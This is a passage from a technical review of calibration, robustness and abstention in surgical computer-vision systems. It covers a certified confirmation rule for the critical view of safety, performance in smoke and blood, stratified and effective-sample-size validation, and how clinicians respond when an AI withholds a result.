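Before downloading the test labels, Xiang and colleagues fixed their protocol, code, models and thresholds and recorded a digital fingerprint of all 34 files, which would reveal any later change. They then ran the planned test once. Few studies of surgical AI take even this precaution, but no outside party recorded the date of the fingerprints, so readers have to trust the team that these steps happened in this order.

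The test set contained 62 sufficient videos, 39 disputed ones and 199 clear ones.

| Result on the 300 test videos | Standard calibration | Certified rule |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed videos falsely confirmed | 8 of 39 (21%) | 2 of 39 (5%) |
| Clear videos falsely confirmed | 17 of 199 (9%) | 5 of 199 (3%) |
| All insufficient videos falsely confirmed | 25 of 238 (11%) | 7 of 238 (3%) |
| Sufficient videos confirmed too early | 7 of 62 (11%) | 2 of 62 (3%) |
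| Sufficient videos confirmed on time | 22 of 62 (35%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |
| Confirmations that were right | 29 of 54 (54%) | 8 of 15 (53%) |

Standard calibration kept the overall false-confirmation rate close to its 10% target, but the rate for disputed videos was about twice that. The excess was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the sample was so small that seven false confirmations instead of eight would have raised the p-value to about 0.09. The same pattern appeared in the much larger training set, which makes the finding more convincing.

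The errors also involved important parts of the anatomy. Of the eight disputed videos, five lacked a majority for the two structures entering the gallbladder, and three lacked a majority for the cleared triangle.

The certified rule reduced these errors but also gave up most of the useful confirmations. Much of this loss comes from the network, which does not separate sufficient videos from disputed ones well (AUROC 0.69). Even a threshold chosen in hindsight on the test set would have confirmed only 24% of sufficient videos while keeping the disputed rate within 10%. The certified rule confirmed 13%, including the two that it confirmed too early.

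A stronger network could confirm more of the sufficient videos within the same limit. In the statistical model that Xiang and colleagues fitted to the votes, an ideal recogniser would confirm about 66% of them. But three votes per video do not determine this figure, and the test votes are consistent with any value from 39% to 81%.

### The chance that a confirmation is right

A surgeon who reads that a display has a 10% limit on false confirmation might expect nine out of ten confirmations to be right. In the test, only about half were. The false-confirmation rate is the share of insufficient videos that the display confirms. The surgeon, who sees a confirmation and does not know which kind of view it is, wants the share of confirmations that are right. That share also depends on how common sufficient views are:

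$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{confirmed}) = \frac{s\,t}{s\,t + (1-s)\,f}$$

Here $s$ is the share of sufficient videos, $t$ is the share of those videos that the display confirms, and $f$ is the false-confirmation rate. The stricter threshold reduced correct confirmations from 29 to 8 and false ones from 25 to 7. Both fell by a factor of about 3.6, so their ratio hardly changed.

The same display would therefore be more reliable in some hospitals than in others. If the certified rule kept its test values for $t$ (0.129) and $f$ (0.029), about 87% of confirmations would be right where surgeons achieved the CVS in 60% of operations, but only 33% where they achieved it in 10%. Confirmations would be least reliable in hospitals with poor technique, which have the most to gain from an independent check.

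The "keep verifying" message is no more informative. Under the certified rule, the display showed it in 285 of the 300 videos. The view was insufficient in 231 of those (81%), compared with 79% of all 300 videos. A surgeon who saw the message would therefore have learned almost nothing about the view.

A developer could set a limit on the share of confirmations that are wrong. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to do this for a classifier that may abstain, by limiting the error rate among the answers it gives. Xiang and colleagues tried the equivalent for the CVS, but no threshold passed on their training videos, even when they allowed 30% of confirmations to be wrong. This seems a more serious limitation than the low number of confirmations, because the surgeon would rely on the probability that a confirmation is correct.

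### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that all three raters could be wrong about the anatomy, for example by accepting a view in which the surgeon had mistaken one duct for another. Xiang and colleagues reply that bile duct injuries are rare and that no CVS dataset records them, so they use "safe" only to mean that an independent panel would agree with the confirmation. That is a reasonable target for a second opinion, but meeting it would not show that the rule reduces injuries.

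A related objection is that the panel may not represent the wider pool of experts. If 14 of the 20 experts would accept a view but the panel rejects it, a network that confirms the view is arguably right. The fitted model suggests that this matters most for very good recognisers. With a recogniser about as accurate as those tested, most of the pool would reject 56% of the disputed videos that standard calibration confirms, compared with 23% for the ideal recogniser.

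Xiang and colleagues argue that even the ideal recogniser would override a substantial minority of experts, which they consider unacceptable in a safety check. But it is hard to call a recogniser unsafe when most experts would agree with most of its disputed confirmations. The objection is weaker at the accuracy of current networks. Larger panels would help to settle it by showing how many experts accept each disputed view.

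The mathematical guarantee also does not exactly cover the system that Xiang and colleagues tested. They calibrated one threshold on scores from five versions of the network, then assigned each test video to just one version. Videos from the same hospital or rater are not independent. The population also changed, as disputed videos fell from 27% of insufficient ones in training to 16% in the test.

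Xiang and colleagues acknowledge all this and offer practical checks instead. When they calibrated each version separately, on videos not used to train it, the rule again confirmed two of the 39 disputed test videos. They also left out each vendor or country in turn, set the threshold on the remaining videos, and applied it to the group left out. Counting each video once for its country and once for its vendor, the certified rule falsely confirmed 12 of 238 disputed cases, compared with 49 for standard calibration. The protection is therefore probably real, although for one camera vendor in the test set, the certified rule falsely confirmed five of 36 insufficient videos (14%).

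The test also cannot show that the error rate on disputed videos is below the 10% limit. With two errors in 39 videos, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 15%, so the true rate could be above the limit. Only zero errors would have brought the bound below 10%. Xiang and colleagues had expected 58 disputed videos. They fairly describe their result as an absence of evidence that the rule breaks its limits.

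Finally, surgeons may ignore a check that rarely confirms. Xiang and colleagues concede that a surgeon who has to establish the CVS anyway gains little from an occasional confirmation, and that frequent "not yet" messages could cause alarm fatigue. They tried naming the missing criterion to tell the surgeon what to look for, but the system flagged only 43–57% of missing criteria, and it flagged all the missing ones in just 15% of disputed videos.

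They therefore see the rule as a conservative second check and an aid to documentation. They think a confirmation should prompt the surgeon's own check and does not authorise clipping. They argue that the rule is valuable mainly because it rarely endorses a view that experts disagree about, since automation bias could make a wrong confirmation especially persuasive in those cases.

Documentation may be the more realistic use for now, since a delayed or missing answer does no harm during the operation. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* (Dayan, Ortenzi and Nizri, 2026) describes inaccurate operative reports and missing images as obstacles to quality assurance, and compares an AI platform with surgeons' written reports. Experts would still need to review the record if about half of its confirmations were wrong.

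No surgeon has used the certified rule during an operation, and studies of similar systems give little evidence of how surgeons would respond. Cosma and colleagues found one CVS classifier that researchers had validated live, in 40 elective operations. The live studies they reviewed were inconsistent in reporting how often alerts appeared and how often surgeons overrode them. A developer would need both figures to judge whether surgeons would keep paying attention to a display that showed "keep verifying" in 95 operations out of 100.

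## Smoke, blood and unfamiliar scenes: whether calibration survives

The SAGES organisers accepted only videos with a clear view of the operation, so neither the challenge results nor the certified rule shows what happens when the view gets worse. In ordinary surgery, heated instruments produce smoke, blood covers tissue and tools, and the light may be poor. Accuracy usually falls in these conditions, and a display stays calibrated only if its confidence values fall by the same amount.

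### Replaying the same movements in smoke and blood

The effect of smoke is hard to isolate in ordinary recordings because surgeons create smoke by using heated instruments on tissue, so smoky frames also differ from clear ones in where the tools are. In *SegSTRONG-C*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) separated the two by recording the movements of a da Vinci surgical robot and replaying them over animal tissue. They filmed each movement in clear conditions, then with fog from a machine, fake blood, a dimmed camera light or different background tissue. They also replayed the movements against a black background, which made the tools easy to outline. They used the same outlines for every version, so no annotator had to guess where a tool lay behind the smoke.

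Ten teams entered a competition based on the recordings, submitting systems for outlining the tools. They had 11 clear 30-second recordings for training and three more for checking their systems against changed backgrounds. The organisers used another three for the test. The Dice scores below cover three standard networks, the two leading teams' systems, and one standard network retrained with examples of every condition.

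| System | Clear | New background | Blood | Smoke | Low light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet++ | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.782 |
| nnUNet | 0.970 | 0.945 | 0.752 | 0.884 | 0.678 |
| Mask2Former | 0.958 | 0.923 | 0.750 | 0.867 | 0.741 |
| Team UBCRCL | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.942 | 0.943 | 0.903 |
| Team ICVS-2AI | 0.971 | 0.953 | 0.915 | 0.966 | 0.910 |
| UNet++, retrained | 0.969 | not reported | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.941 |

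Scores on clear images were poor predictors of scores on difficult ones. UNet++ and nnUNet both scored 0.970 on clear images, but on images with blood one scored 0.931 and the other 0.752.

Ding and colleagues report that the winners averaged 0.939 across blood, smoke and low light, but this average uses the best team's score in each condition. The best single team, ICVS-2AI, averaged 0.930. Both leading teams knew which conditions to expect and adapted their training to them, so their models might do worse with something unexpected, such as a smeared lens.

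Once its training data included smoke and blood, UNet++ did about as well in those conditions as on clear images, so most of the earlier drop in performance came from unfamiliarity. In low light it still did worse than on clear images, probably because a dark image contains less information. Retraining can also require a lot of data. The number of extra frames needed was about a fifth of the number in the clear training set for smoke and about four-fifths for blood.

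Smoke and blood also caused different errors. Networks sometimes marked patches of smoke as tools, and they missed parts of tools hidden by blood. A percentage averaged over marked pixels, like the London system's, might drop when a network marks smoke but not when it misses part of a tool under blood.

### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

Ding and colleagues measured overlap and edge accuracy but not calibration, so their results do not show whether the networks' confidence fell too. Few studies appear to measure calibration as the view deteriorates in surgical or endoscopic video. The closest is *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), which develops a monitor to detect errors in surgical-instrument outlines when image quality is poor. It cites earlier evidence that uncertainty values can be calibrated on average but fail on individual cases, and that networks can remain overconfident when an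 outline is wrong. *Enhancing Surgical Documentation through Multimodal Visual-Temporal Transformers and Generative AI* (2025) reports an ECE of only 0.0075 on surgical video, but a single figure cannot show whether calibration would hold in smoke.

Better evidence comes from other medical images. *CRS-Bench* (2026) degrades retinal photographs, skin images and chest X-rays and measures discrimination and calibration separately. On the skin images, two networks still separated the classes well, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose by 0.113 and 0.094. One network's ECE on retinal photographs rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. On chest X-rays, the rise never exceeded 0.038. Across 43 comparisons, loss of discrimination and loss of calibration correlated at 0.63, so one accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. A developer who finds that a system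 still ranks cases well in smoke therefore has to check its percentages separately.

*Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tested segmentation on images with added blur, fog and changes in brightness. Combining several networks into an ensemble improved the outlines but did not reliably correct the confidence values.

### What surgical studies usually measure

The lack of calibration results goes beyond smoke and blood. *Surgical computer vision for intraoperative decision-support* (Buchanan, Connor and colleagues, 2026) is a scoping review of 113 studies from general surgery, which together used 41 performance measures. Most studies relied on accuracy, recall and similar summaries. Calibration was not among the most frequently reported measures for any of the review's five tasks, which include identifying anatomy and tracking instruments. Buchanan and colleagues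 recommend reporting calibration, for example with a Brier score or a calibration plot, and testing for robustness to smoke, blood and glare.

Only 13 of the studies (12%) involved real-time use during surgery, and the same number described external validation. Only one of the real-time studies showed that its system worked with several endoscope systems.

Readers often cannot tell whether a test included difficult frames. Carstens, Vasisht and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for surgical scene understanding*, reviewed 188 studies of abdominal surgery. Of these, 72% did not discuss data selection and only 11% gave details of exclusions, such as frames with heavy smoke or a dirty lens. A developer who removes those frames before testing may get excellent calibration that applies only to clear views.

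### Why pooled validation fails

Suppose a display shows 90% on 500 clear frames and 500 smoky ones. The opposite errors, which partly cancelled in the earlier example of smoke, now cancel completely:

| Frames | Confidence | Correct | Observed frequency | Error in the confidence value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 clear | 90% | 480 | 96% | 6 points too low |
| 500 smoky | 90% | 420 | 84% | 6 points too high |
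| All 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 90% | None |

The pooled ECE is zero, but when a surgeon sees 90% confidence, the result is wrong in one in 25 clear frames and about one in six smoky frames. Collecting more frames in the same proportions would only make this misleading average more precise.

The average also depends on how common smoke is. The same system would be right 86% of the time in a phase of surgery where 80% of frames are smoky, and 95% of the time in one where only 10% are. Two hospitals could therefore reach different conclusions about its calibration, even if its behavior in smoky frames and its behavior in clear frames were the same at both.

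### Testing calibration in separate groups

The remedy is to divide the test cases into groups, or strata, and check calibration in each. Five ways of dividing them seem important:

| Division | Example groups | Who or what supplies the label |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | First or repeat operation | Patient's record |
| Phase | Opening the bone, removing the tumour | Surgeon reviewing the video |
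| Structure | Sella, carotid artery | Expert's reference outline |
| Camera | Maker, resolution, straight or angled endoscope | Equipment log |
| Visual condition | Clear, smoke, blood, low light, blur | Independent raters |

The raters should judge the visual conditions without seeing the system's output, since a bad outline might lead them to rate the view as bad. They also need written definitions, such as counting smoke only if it hides part of the structure's edge.

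If the display is to use a different calibration in smoke, software must detect the smoke during the operation. The developer then has to test calibration using the software's labels as well as the raters'. Suppose the software labels 100 of the 500 smoky frames as clear, and the results are correct in 84 of them. The results in frames the software labels clear would then be right 94% of the time instead of 96%.

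Separate results for each structure can reveal large calibration errors. In the breast ultrasound study by Alsaid and colleagues, ECE in the lesion was 0.169, about eight times the whole-image figure, and using separate temperatures reduced it only to 0.081.

Cameras vary even within one type of surgery. Pituitary surgeons may use high-definition, 3D or 4K endoscopes, as Tanioka, Natori and Morofuji (2026) describe in *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery*. They may also switch to an angled endoscope during an operation to see around corners. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) warns that a metric can change with a recording's resolution and frame rate even when the classifier stays the same. *RobustSurg* (2025) reports results for two outside centres separately, which is better than pooling them.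 But if each hospital has its own type of camera, such results cannot separate the camera's effect from that of the surgeons or patients.

### Combinations too rare to test

Three phases, three cameras and five visual conditions give 45 combinations for one structure. Many would have fewer than 22 cases, the minimum needed to support a 10% error limit even when there are no errors. A developer can test each camera and condition separately, then add the combinations that are common or dangerous, such as blood in the view while the surgeon removes bone near a carotid artery. It is best to choose these combinations in advance, because if a developer tested all 45 at the usual 5% significance level, about two would look miscalibrated by chance.

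A model's results in smoke alone and blood alone may not predict its results when both are present. Ding and colleagues also tested a tool detector on videos of real operations. When they trained it without artificially varied images, its average precision was 0.588 in blood, 0.553 in smoke and 0.497 in both. When they added standard artificial variations to the training images, the scores were 0.736, 0.738 and 0.738, so the combination was no worse than either condition alone.

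Developers can also merge groups. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), a study of general image-and-language models, combined all severity levels for each type of image damage because the calibration plots for single levels were too noisy. In surgery, merging light smoke with heavy smoke could hide the cases of most concern. Staged recordings like those in SegSTRONG-C could at least reveal gross failures in rare combinations. Until a developer has enough real cases, the safest course is to show no percentage for those combinations.

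### Why 3,000 frames may count as 59

Results from one operation tend to be right or wrong together, because the frames share the same patient, surgeon and camera. Statisticians estimate how many independent frames would provide the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames and $m$ is the number per video. The intra-video correlation $\rho$ is 0 if results within a video are no more alike than results from different videos, and 1 if the results within each video are either all correct or all incorrect. With 3,000 frames, 100 per video and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 3,000/50.5, or about 59.

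Suppose 90% of the 3,000 results are correct. If the frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 91%. With an effective sample size of 59 frames, it would run from about 80% to 95%.

Labelling more frames from the same 30 videos hardly helps. Even 1,000 frames per video would be worth only 60 independent frames, while ten per video would be worth 55. If the developer then recorded 30 more operations and labelled ten frames from each, the total would be worth about 109.

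The SegSTRONG-C test has 1,800 frames per condition, but they come from only three recordings. With the same assumed correlation, they would carry about as much information as six independent frames, so small differences between the leading teams mean little. In the review by Carstens and colleagues, 35% of studies pooled results over frames without accounting for patients. Another common mistake, made by 30% of the studies, is to split one patient's frames between training and testing.

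Even a careful split may not be enough if the network saw the test videos during pretraining. For *ATLAS* (2026), a set of surgical videos with outlined anatomy, the researchers kept each video within one part of the split. They also chose a network that had not been pretrained on YouTube videos, to make sure it had not seen theirs.

### Three gates before a result appears

A display can check each frame with an image-quality gate before showing a result. The gate measures properties such as brightness and sharpness, or uses a small network to recognise smoke and blur, and usually takes little computation. Eye-screening systems use this kind of check to catch ungradable photographs, but an image-quality gate cannot detect unfamiliar anatomy in a sharp, well-lit image.

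A gate that rejected all smoky images would also hide good results. ICVS-2AI scored 0.966 in smoke, almost the same as on clear images, so most of the hidden outlines would have been good. In the example of 1,000 frames, the gate would remove 80 wrong results and 420 correct ones. The remaining results would be right 96% of the time, so the display would also have to stop showing the 90% figure. *Beyond Uncertainty* controls for this problem by testing whether a monitor predicts failed outlines or merely recognises degraded images.

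An uncertainty gate compares the answers of several networks, or of one network run several times with small random changes. If the answers differ too much, the display withholds the result. This can catch difficult cases in sharp images, but it misses errors that all the networks share, which are likely if the networks were trained on the same data.

The main drawback of combining several networks is slower processing. Carstens and colleagues found that the studies reporting a processing time averaged about 70 milliseconds per frame. Running five such networks in turn would take about 350 milliseconds and allow about three updates a second, compared with 24 in the London system. Running them in parallel would be faster but would need roughly five times the computing power. *MEGAN* (2025), a system for endoscopy video, reduces processing time by using networks that each estimate uncertainty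 in a single pass, although it still combines several of them.

An unfamiliar-scene gate compares the current frame with the training images, usually using features that the main network has already computed, so it adds little time. It can detect a new camera or rare anatomy even when the network's confidence is high. However, it misses hard cases that resemble the training images, and it may reject frames with harmless changes, such as a new instrument.

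*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) combines an ensemble with a test for unfamiliar scenes. The researchers first measure the robot's uncertainty in familiar scenes. During suturing, the system tests whether the current uncertainty is unusual and, if so, returns control to the surgeon. The test has a 5% significance level, so about one familiar step in 20 could cause a false alarm. A display that checked 24 frames a second at that rate would average more than one false alarm per second. Requiring several unusual frames in a row would reduce false alarms but delay real warnings.

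### Confidence maps for surgical depth

An ensemble does not have to run during the operation. Asad, Colleoni and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-aware Monocular Depth Estimation for Minimally Invasive Surgery*, used one to train a single network that estimates the distance to each point in an endoscope image. The five networks in the ensemble compare the left and right images from a stereo endoscope. They tend to disagree where smoke, glare or blur spoils the view. For each pixel, the researchers convert the variance $v$ of the five answers into a confidence value:

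$$P = e^{-v/(2\sigma^2)}$$

The single network learns to predict depth and confidence from one image, using two small extra layers for the confidence map. On the main dataset, average relative depth error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, and the share of marked instrument points with a depth error of at most 2 mm rose from 72.4% to 77.9%.

Surgeons cannot yet read the confidence values as literal probabilities. The constant $\sigma$ controls how quickly confidence falls as disagreement grows. With a variance of 0.49, confidence would be 38% if $\sigma$ were 0.5, 61% if it were 0.7 and 78% if it were 1.0. Asad and colleagues chose 0.7 after comparing the accuracy of the depth estimates. To calibrate the map, they could count an estimate as correct if its error is within 2 mm, then measure how often estimates at each confidence value are correct.

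The paper does not report a calibration error or the system's running time. The main test used one clinical video, and the researchers work for the device manufacturer Medtronic. The single network also has the ensemble's weakness, because it learns to assign high confidence wherever the five networks agree on a wrong answer.

### Recalibration after a change of camera, hospital or model

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a network that classified images of the bowel but concentrated on a green inset in the corner of the screen instead of the bowel lining. Switching to an endoscope system without that inset could change both the network's answer and its confidence, even if the anatomy were identical.

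A new model version is the easiest change to test. The developer can run it on stored videos that already have reference labels, as long as those videos were not used in its training. The London group added its trial patients to the training data, so it could no longer use them to test new versions. A new camera is harder to test, because old videos do not show what it would have recorded. The hospital has to record and label new operations, and the same is true when the system moves to another hospital.

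The developer should fit the correction on some patients and test it on others. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) did this for a heart measurement that its model overestimated by 5.53 percentage points on average. The researchers fitted a linear correction to a random half of 100 cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 2,000 times. They rejected testing the correction on the same cases used to fit it because that would be circular. The correction worked because most of the error was a consistent offset. Temperature scaling could similarly help if a new camera made the system overconfident everywhere.

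In *CRS-Bench*, standard corrections reduced ECE by 54–77% but left discrimination almost unchanged. If a new camera stops the system from reliably ranking good outlines above bad ones, the developer needs to retrain it.

A calibration correction that works in artificial smoke may fail with a new camera. In the MRI study *CARD*, one calibration method did best on artificially damaged heart scans but lost much of its advantage when the scanner or hospital changed. A developer could borrow the design of *DepthPolyp* (2026), which trains polyp segmentation models on clean or degraded images and tests each model on both. The developer would fit a correction to clear or smoky frames from one camera, then test it on every other combination of camera and smoke condition to see where it stops working.

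Thirty operations with 100 frames each, again equivalent to about 59 independent frames, would give only a rough check. If results marked 90% were right 80% of the time with the new camera, the 95% interval would run from about 68% to 88%, which is enough to show that 90% was too high. If they were right 84% of the time, as in the smoky frames, the interval would include 90%. The hospital could keep showing the outlines during this period but hide the percentages.

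Conditions can also change within a single operation. In *Conformal forecasting for surgical instrument trajectory*, Sangalli, Sarwin and colleagues (2025) used 144 videos of pituitary surgery to calculate uncertainty intervals for instrument movement. One peer reviewer objected that lighting, instruments and the operative field can change over several hours, and that the paper did not discuss how the intervals would remain valid. Comparing calibration early and late in the same operations would test whether the intervals stay valid, without a new camera or more patients.

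## Choosing when to withhold a result, and what the user does next

A display that withholds doubtful results needs a score that ranks bad results lowest and a threshold below which it shows nothing. A study of camera guidance in surgery tests both.

### A second model decides which points to report

In keyhole surgery, the camera has to follow the surgeon's work. Software that helps steer it needs to locate the centre of surgical action, the point in the image around which the surgeon is working. In *Selective Surgical Action-Center Localization*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one network to locate this point and a second model to decide whether to report it.

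The 5,000 frames came from 50 operations. Annotators marked a centre in 3,547 frames and labelled the other 1,453 "NA" because the centre was absent or ambiguous. The target event is a correct point, meaning that the frame has an annotated centre and the reported point lies within 10% of the image diagonal of it, about 220 pixels in a full-size frame. Any point reported in an NA frame is therefore wrong.

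The first network, the locator, predicts a point for every frame. The second model, the scorer, is a logistic regression that combines 523 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Most of these numbers summarise the image, and the rest describe the predicted point, the heatmap it came from and the locator's estimate of whether the frame has a centre. Xue and colleagues trained the scorer to predict whether the locator's point was correct, using ten operations that the locator had not trained on. A locator usually makes fewer mistakes on its own training images, so using those would give the scorer too few errors to learn from.

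Xue and colleagues compared a baseline locator with one also trained to reduce the distance to the true centre. They selected points using either the scorer or entropy, which measures how spread out the heatmap is. To make the comparison fair, every version had to show 80 points per 100 frames in each operation.

| Locator | Selection | Correct before selection | Correct but withheld | Correct and shown | Selective error |
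|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Entropy | 46.58 | 3.08 | 43.50 | 45.63% |
| Baseline | Scorer | 46.58 | 2.38 | 44.20 | 44.75% |
| Improved | Entropy | 49.07 | 6.15 | 42.92 | 46.35% |
| Improved | Scorer | 49.07 | 2.99 | 46.08 | 42.40% |

The improved locator found 2.49 more correct points per 100 frames, but selection by entropy discarded all of that gain. With the scorer, 1.88 of those extra points remained (95% interval 0.94 to 2.79). A developer who upgrades the main network therefore has to test the selection rule again.

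The scorer's exact training target mattered little. A version trained only to predict whether the frame had a centre showed only 0.03 fewer correct points per 100 frames. The gain may be slightly overestimated, because earlier analyses of the same operations had influenced the choice of method.

An error rate of 42% is still very high, partly because of the quota. About 29% of frames have no centre, so a system that must show a point on 80 of every 100 frames will get at least nine wrong, however good its scorer is.

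A quota also requires the system to rank all the frames from an operation, which it can do only once the operation is over, so a live display needs a fixed threshold instead. Xue and colleagues set a threshold to show 80% of points on the development operations. On new operations, coverage averaged 79% but ranged from 25.5% of frames in one operation to all frames in another.

### Risk–coverage curves and the cost of an error

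A risk–coverage curve plots selective error, also called risk, against coverage. To draw it, the developer sorts the results from the highest score to the lowest and recalculates the error rate after adding each one. For the improved locator with its scorer, the curve rises from 42% at 80% coverage to 51% at full coverage. A score unrelated to correctness would give a roughly flat line at 51%.

The curve averages over all the results shown, so it can hide a high error rate among the last ones added. Moving from 80% to full coverage adds 20 points per 100 frames, and 17 of them (85%) are wrong, but the average error rate rises by only nine percentage points.

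To choose a threshold, the developer can compare costs. Suppose that a wrong result costs $C_w$, a withheld result costs $C_a$ and a correct result costs nothing. Showing a result with error probability $e$ costs $e\,C_w$ on average, so it is cheaper than withholding when

$$e\,C_w < C_a, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad e < \frac{C_a}{C_w}$$

If a wrong result costs ten times as much as a withheld one, the display should show a result only when its error probability is below 10%. This is a form of Chow's rule (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version, in which the system answers only if the more likely class has a probability above 1 minus the cost of withholding relative to that of an error.

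Suppose a system produces 300 results in three equal groups:

| Error probability | Results | Wrong | Cost if shown | Cost if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 8% | 100 | 8 | 80 | 100 |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 200 | 100 |

Showing the first two groups and withholding the third gives the lowest total loss, 200, with a selective error of 5%. Showing all three would give a loss of 300, even though the average error rate would be exactly 10%. The 10% limit applies to each result, so a developer who applied it to the average would wrongly show the third group.

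The ten-to-one ratio is a judgement about harm and can differ between structures and steps of an operation. The certified rule for the critical view of safety avoids this judgement by limiting error rates directly, but someone still has to choose the limits.

### How miscalibration moves the threshold

The cost rule works only if the error probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the system in the example is overconfident and outputs error probabilities of 0.8%, 3.2% and 8% for the three groups. All are below the 10% threshold, so the display shows everything and the cost rises from 200 to 300. The developer would have to lower the threshold to 4% to get the right selection. If the system instead output double the true probabilities (4%, 16% and 40%), the display would withhold the middle group, although 92% of its results are right, and the cost would be 220.

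In the two-class system that needed a temperature of 1.6, results with a stated confidence of 90% are right about 80% of the time. To limit the true error to 10%, the display should require a stated confidence of about 97%.

Temperature scaling can correct the threshold for withholding a result, but not the ranking of cases by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) argues that developers need to improve this ranking to get closer to ideal selection.

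The system with the best calibration may not be the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of obtaining confidence values from models that answer questions about medical images. On one test, an existing method had an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693 for separating right answers from wrong ones. The paper's own method had a worse ECE, 0.184, but an AUROC of 0.926, which makes it more promising for deciding what to withhold. On the hardest test, the original model was right only 23.8% of the time, with an ECE of 0.656 and an AUROC of 0.486. Recalibration could have lowered its confidence, but no threshold would have separated right answers from wrong ones.

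Calibration that holds only on average also causes problems. In the earlier example of 1,000 frames at 90% confidence, results were wrong in 4% of clear frames and 16% of smoky ones. With a cost ratio of ten, showing every result costs 1,000, while withholding only the smoky frames costs 700. A single confidence threshold cannot separate the two groups because both have the same confidence. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes earlier work that found Chow's rule performed poorly when probability estimates were substantially wrong, and that proposed separate thresholds for different classes. Setting separate thresholds for clear and smoky views would apply the same idea.

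### Abstaining, deferring and marking a result as doubtful

Deferring means abstaining and also passing the decision to a person, as when screening software sends an uncertain scan to a doctor. In an operating room, the surgeon is already responsible for the decision, so deferring may change little besides the wording of the message, unless it also prompts the surgeon to call a colleague.

The display can also show the result with a warning. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, call this selective friction and propose a yellow flag beside uncertain predictions. The flag preserves information that abstention would discard, but the user still sees a guess that may be wrong. Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on legal grounds and acknowledge that its effect on decision quality is uncertain.

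The cost of withholding depends on how well the person does without the result. Konuk and colleagues therefore count the errors of the system and the doctor together:

$$R_{\text{joint}}(\tau) = R_m(\tau) + R_h(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is coverage, $R_m$ is the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly, and $R_h$ is the share that it refers and the doctor gets wrong. Suppose a system makes 100 errors when it answers all 1,000 cases. If it withholds 200 of them, it makes 40 errors in the other 800, a selective error of 5%. Selective error stays at 5% however the doctor does on the 200 referred cases, but total errors fall to 80 if the doctor makes 40 errors and rise to 110 if the doctor makes 70.

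Konuk and colleagues applied this measure to ovarian ultrasound examinations of 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors' opinions on each. Combining doctors and AI worked better than either alone. For ultrasound machines absent from the AI's training data, the combination raised the F1 score, which balances missed tumours against false alarms, by about 4% over both and took 75% less of the doctors' time.

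Each method also had a best level of coverage, below which referring more cases made the results worse. For familiar hospitals and machines, that level was 95% with temperature scaling and 60% with one of the other methods. Temperature scaling gave the best joint results in that setting, although it had not improved ECE in these data. Konuk and colleagues warn that a threshold chosen on familiar data may not suit a new hospital.

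The doctors in this study gave their opinions separately, and the researchers combined them with the AI's answers afterwards. The calculation therefore assumes that doctors perform the same when they know an AI has declined to answer.

### What people do when the system declines

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on 198 people recruited online, who looked for animals in photographs from wildlife cameras. Each person judged 80 images on which the AI had deferred: 20 with no message, 20 with a message that the AI had deferred, 20 with the AI's guess, and 20 with both. The two figures marked "about" are derived from the published averages.

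| | AI's guess hidden | AI's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% correct | About 56% correct |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% correct | About 59% correct |

Telling people that the AI had deferred helped them, possibly because they concentrated harder on images they expected to be difficult. Showing them the AI's guess hurt their performance. Without the notice, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7, so the guess would have to be right about 63% of the time to do more good than harm. The researchers had chosen images so that it was right half the time.

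Clinicians responded less well to a similar notice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients described in written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, or none of them. The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the next six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while 134 saw "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

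| For the predictions selected for withholding | Correct treatment decisions | Unnecessary treatment (false positives) | Missed treatment (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its original level but left missed treatment as high as when clinicians saw the mostly wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The paper does not test the difference between 50% and 55% accuracy. A real system would also miss some of its own errors, so its benefit would probably be smaller.

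Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI withheld a result for a condition, clinicians may have taken that as evidence against the condition, or the conditions still on the screen may have come to mind more easily. Either could happen in surgery. If a display outlines the sella but withholds the carotid arteries, a surgeon may assume that no artery is nearby. A message such as "carotid: cannot locate" would be clearer than a blank space, but it might not be enough, because the clinicians in this study saw an explicit message and had to confirm that they understood it before continuing.

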